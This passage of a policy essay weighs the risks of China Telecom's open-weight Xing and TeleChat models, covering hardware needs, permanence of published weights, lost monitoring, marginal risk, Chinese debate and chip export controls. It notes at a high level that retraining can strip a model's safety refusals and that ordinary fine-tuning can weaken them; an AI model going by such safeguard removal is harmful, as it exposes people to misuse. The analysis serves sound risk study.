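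Yao is only partly right to count this as sovereignty. DeepSeek can't take back the weights, but Malaysia will need new chips every few years, and a Chinese supplier could refuse to sell them just as an American one could.

### One model on one desktop

Xing4.0-29B-A4B, the small model of September 2026, has 29 billion parameters. They take up about 58 GB when stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 14.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The mixture-of-experts design saves computation by using only 4 billion parameters for each token, but the computer still has to hold all 29 billion in memory because the next token may need different experts.

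A good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB of memory. The 4-bit version fits on one, with some room left for the user's text, which also takes up memory. The 16-bit version needs a large workstation card or several smaller ones. Daws's description of the model as fit for a single desktop GPU is therefore easy to believe for a compressed copy, which may lose a little accuracy.

A clinic that buys such a machine can summarise patients' notes without sending them to China Telecom or anyone else, train the model on its own forms, keep working through an internet outage and use the same version for ten years. If the clinic used a hosted service instead, China Telecom could log and screen its requests, suspend its account and fix a fault for every customer on the same day. China Telecom can do none of this with a copy on the clinic's own machine, or with one that a fraudster runs on the same graphics card.

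Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, either. In its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. Ollama opened a network connection by default and did not check who was using it, so organisations that ran DeepSeek this way risked letting outsiders take sensitive data.

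Xing4.1-Preview, by contrast, is too large for any gaming card. Its 285 billion parameters take up 570 GB at 16 bits and 142.5 GB even at 4 bits. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because only they can afford to run and retrain them. But they also point out that a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards once and publish the result for less skilled people to download. Those people would still need the hardware, but they could rent it.

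### Objections and replies

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues explain that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, so a flaw in a popular model can persist in all the products built on it.

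Defenders of open weights can reply that permanence is the reason to release them, because a clinic or a country that relies on a model wants to be sure that nobody can take it away. A developer can't promise this to good users while keeping the power to withdraw the model from bad ones, but it can release the model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. No evidence of a similar staged release of Xing4.1-Preview has turned up.

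The loss of monitoring is harder to answer. Tse and colleagues concede that the providers of closed models also see only part of what their customers do, and people misuse hosted models too. Developers can put identifying marks in a model's weights or output, which may help trace a modified copy, but a user can remove them with some effort. A hosted provider can still act on the first report of abuse, which the publisher of a downloadable model can't do.

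A chat model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo this, even by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. The clinic that trains the model on its own forms may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

The most promising reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model the missing information in a document or through a search tool.

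China Telecom filters its training text, and the effects of filtering remain after a model is published. But the filters that Li and his co-authors describe targeted offensive, politically sensitive or personal material, so they may have missed text such as a manual on growing a pathogen. Outsiders would need to know how much hazardous technical knowledge the filtering removed to judge whether it makes these models safer to publish.

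### How much does one more model add?

The strongest defence of China Telecom's releases is that their marginal risk is low, meaning that they add little to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. One more model makes little difference if a would-be attacker can download a better one elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues turn this into a sliding scale. A release that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them would need standardised tests, and one well below them would need lighter measures. On this scale, Xing4.0-29B-A4B almost certainly belongs in the lightest class. Xing4.1-Preview is harder to place, but it was not the strongest open model when it came out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had already unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, which Alex He, in *Will China Keep Its AI Models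 Open Source?*, calls China's most powerful open-weight model to date.

A model's added risk should be judged against other models the same person could run. Someone with one gaming card could not run Kimi K3, so the 29-billion-parameter model should be compared with other small models. Many were already available, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025. A small model that was mediocre overall could still add risk if it were unusually good at one dangerous task.

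The extra risk is easier to see with the most capable open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters because, while it lasts, new abilities are available only through companies that can watch for abuse. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, and reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

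The marginal argument has a weakness that no single developer can fix. Each developer can point to the others' models to argue that its own adds little risk, and each release raises the baseline for the next. If, hypothetically, every release increased the total risk by 2%, none would look alarming, yet the risk would double after 35 releases. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without the figures. A state-owned company that publishes a model every few months, in a country where several others do the same, contributes to this cumulative risk.

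Nobody has measured the net effect of publishing model weights on safety. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. AISI's results cover models' abilities rather than the harm they have done. Tse and colleagues leave the danger of people losing control of an AI system altogether out of their framework, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. That is a reasonable limit, but the evidence may be lacking only because few people have looked.

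Before release, a developer can retrain its own model for harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and compare the result with models already available. This gives better evidence than arguing from what others have published. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for biological and cyber misuse and, as Tse and colleagues describe, compared them with other open and closed models to estimate the added risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. No such test of a TeleChat or Xing 4 model has turned up. The case that these models add little risk rests on their general rank, which is decent but indirect evidence.

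### The debate in China

Chinese researchers disagree about open models too, and their emphasis has shifted over two years. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* published two articles on the subject.

The more cautious paper is Zheng and Li's *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (2025). (This Li is Li Jiatong, not Li Xuelong.) They say open development makes repairs faster and audits easier, but warn that malicious users could extract sensitive information from open models or use them to spread falsehoods, and that attackers, like defenders, can study open code. They think closed models bring monopoly and mistrust. They don't choose between the two, but want the state to respect each developer's decision and avoid a familiar trap of Chinese regulation, in which control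 kills an industry and relaxation brings chaos (一管就死、一放就乱).

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, mention privacy, bias and ethics, but they worry more about foreigners cutting China off than about someone misusing a Chinese model. Chinese AI frameworks often build on foreign ones such as PyTorch, most of the common licences come from American bodies, and Chinese developers depend on GitHub and Hugging Face. Users in China could no longer reach Hugging Face directly, and GitHub had previously restricted developers in Iran and Syria. Long and colleagues recommend independent and controllable chips, Chinese platforms for sharing code, and fairly light regulation.

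Official and semi-official texts have since covered misuse more fully. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) read version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. It is broader than the first version and adds material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that open release lowers the barrier to abuse, and that simple safeguards on the provider's side are hard to apply once a model has passed through a long chain of other developers. It added that companies building on an open model often don't know what data went into it and can only add external protections. This is a practical reason to publish more than weights, and it applies to China Telecom, which has disclosed less about its training text over time.

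The framework comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute this to version 2.0, but their reference leads to version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, so it is uncertain which version contains the wording. China Telecom could easily meet the last request by listing prohibited uses in a licence, which TeleChat2.5 appears to lack. A list would deter honest companies more than criminals, and Tse and colleagues note that such terms often disappear when people upload modified copies.

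China's top leadership still favours open models. Communicate Online's *Two AI futures emerge as China champions open models* reported that in July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity", and warned that unequal access to digital infrastructure could create new injustices. Alex He expects China to stay committed to open models "for now", but this depends on conditions that may not last. After the same conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* mentioned media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models. As a state-owned company, China Telecom would have little room to resist a change of policy, though it could not take back the models it has already published.

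### Chips as a lever

Self-reliance in chips also affects how AI can be governed. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, and a government can count chips and stop a shipment, which it can't do with a file of weights. Some supporters of export controls therefore value them for safety as well as military advantage. They hope to slow the most dangerous work, or to offer chips in exchange for the right to check how a rival uses its computing power.

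A working Chinese stack weakens that plan because China Telecom no longer buys the chips Washington could withhold. For now, Washington can still apply pressure by restricting parts and chipmaking tools, since Ascend chips may still contain foreign parts and Chinese factories still want foreign lithography machines. Published weights also weaken the plan, because limits on data-centre chips affect who can train a large model far more than who can run a 14.5 GB model.

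Critics answer that the controls sped up development of the Chinese stack by giving Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Long and colleagues' article is evidence that US restrictions are a motive for building that stack. In one passage, they cite a bill that US senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to cut off AI cooperation with China, and complain that China lacks its own supporting chain from models down to chips. Yao likewise argues that competition between the great powers speeds up technological development, while export controls narrow smaller countries' choices. China Telecom's move from Nvidia to Ascend fits the critics' account.

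Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and published MindSpore's code in 2020, when the United States had already put restrictions on Huawei itself. The broader controls of 2022 came too late to have started the project, but they probably won it customers. Opening MindSpore's code may have helped too. Zheng and Li say that shipments of Ascend chips surged afterwards, though they give no figures. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers in the short run and may leave them with a stronger domestic supplier in the long run. Weighing these two effects would require knowing what companies such as China Telecom would have bought and built without the controls.

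Verification may still be possible on Chinese chips, but Huawei and the Chinese government would have to agree to it. Tse and colleagues describe early work on encrypted models that would run only after the chip had completed an authorised decryption step. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of the leading models. If it did, Huawei would have to build it into Ascend. A foreign government could ask for it but couldn't impose it by refusing a sale.

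### Where this leaves Li's arguments

The reports Li signed come with files that outsiders can study and adapt, which addresses a common complaint that AI developers don't allow this. The reports also give good evidence that a company can train large models on Ascend chips. Neither point addresses the objections about recall, monitoring and removable safeguards, which Li has not discussed in anything found so far.

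Li's argument for inspection doesn't require a public download. A developer can let vetted outsiders test the model before release, as Z.AI did with its security partners. Li's other aim, letting anyone adapt the model and build on it, does require open weights, and it also brings the risk of misuse.

The natural defence for Li would be that releasing TeleChat adds little risk beyond what existing open models already pose, since it has mostly followed stronger ones. Li hasn't made this argument, which would weaken as the TeleChat models improved. Li also hasn't said whether domestic chips should make international checks on AI easier or harder, though Huawei and the Chinese government are at least as responsible for answering that question as the head of a telecoms research institute.
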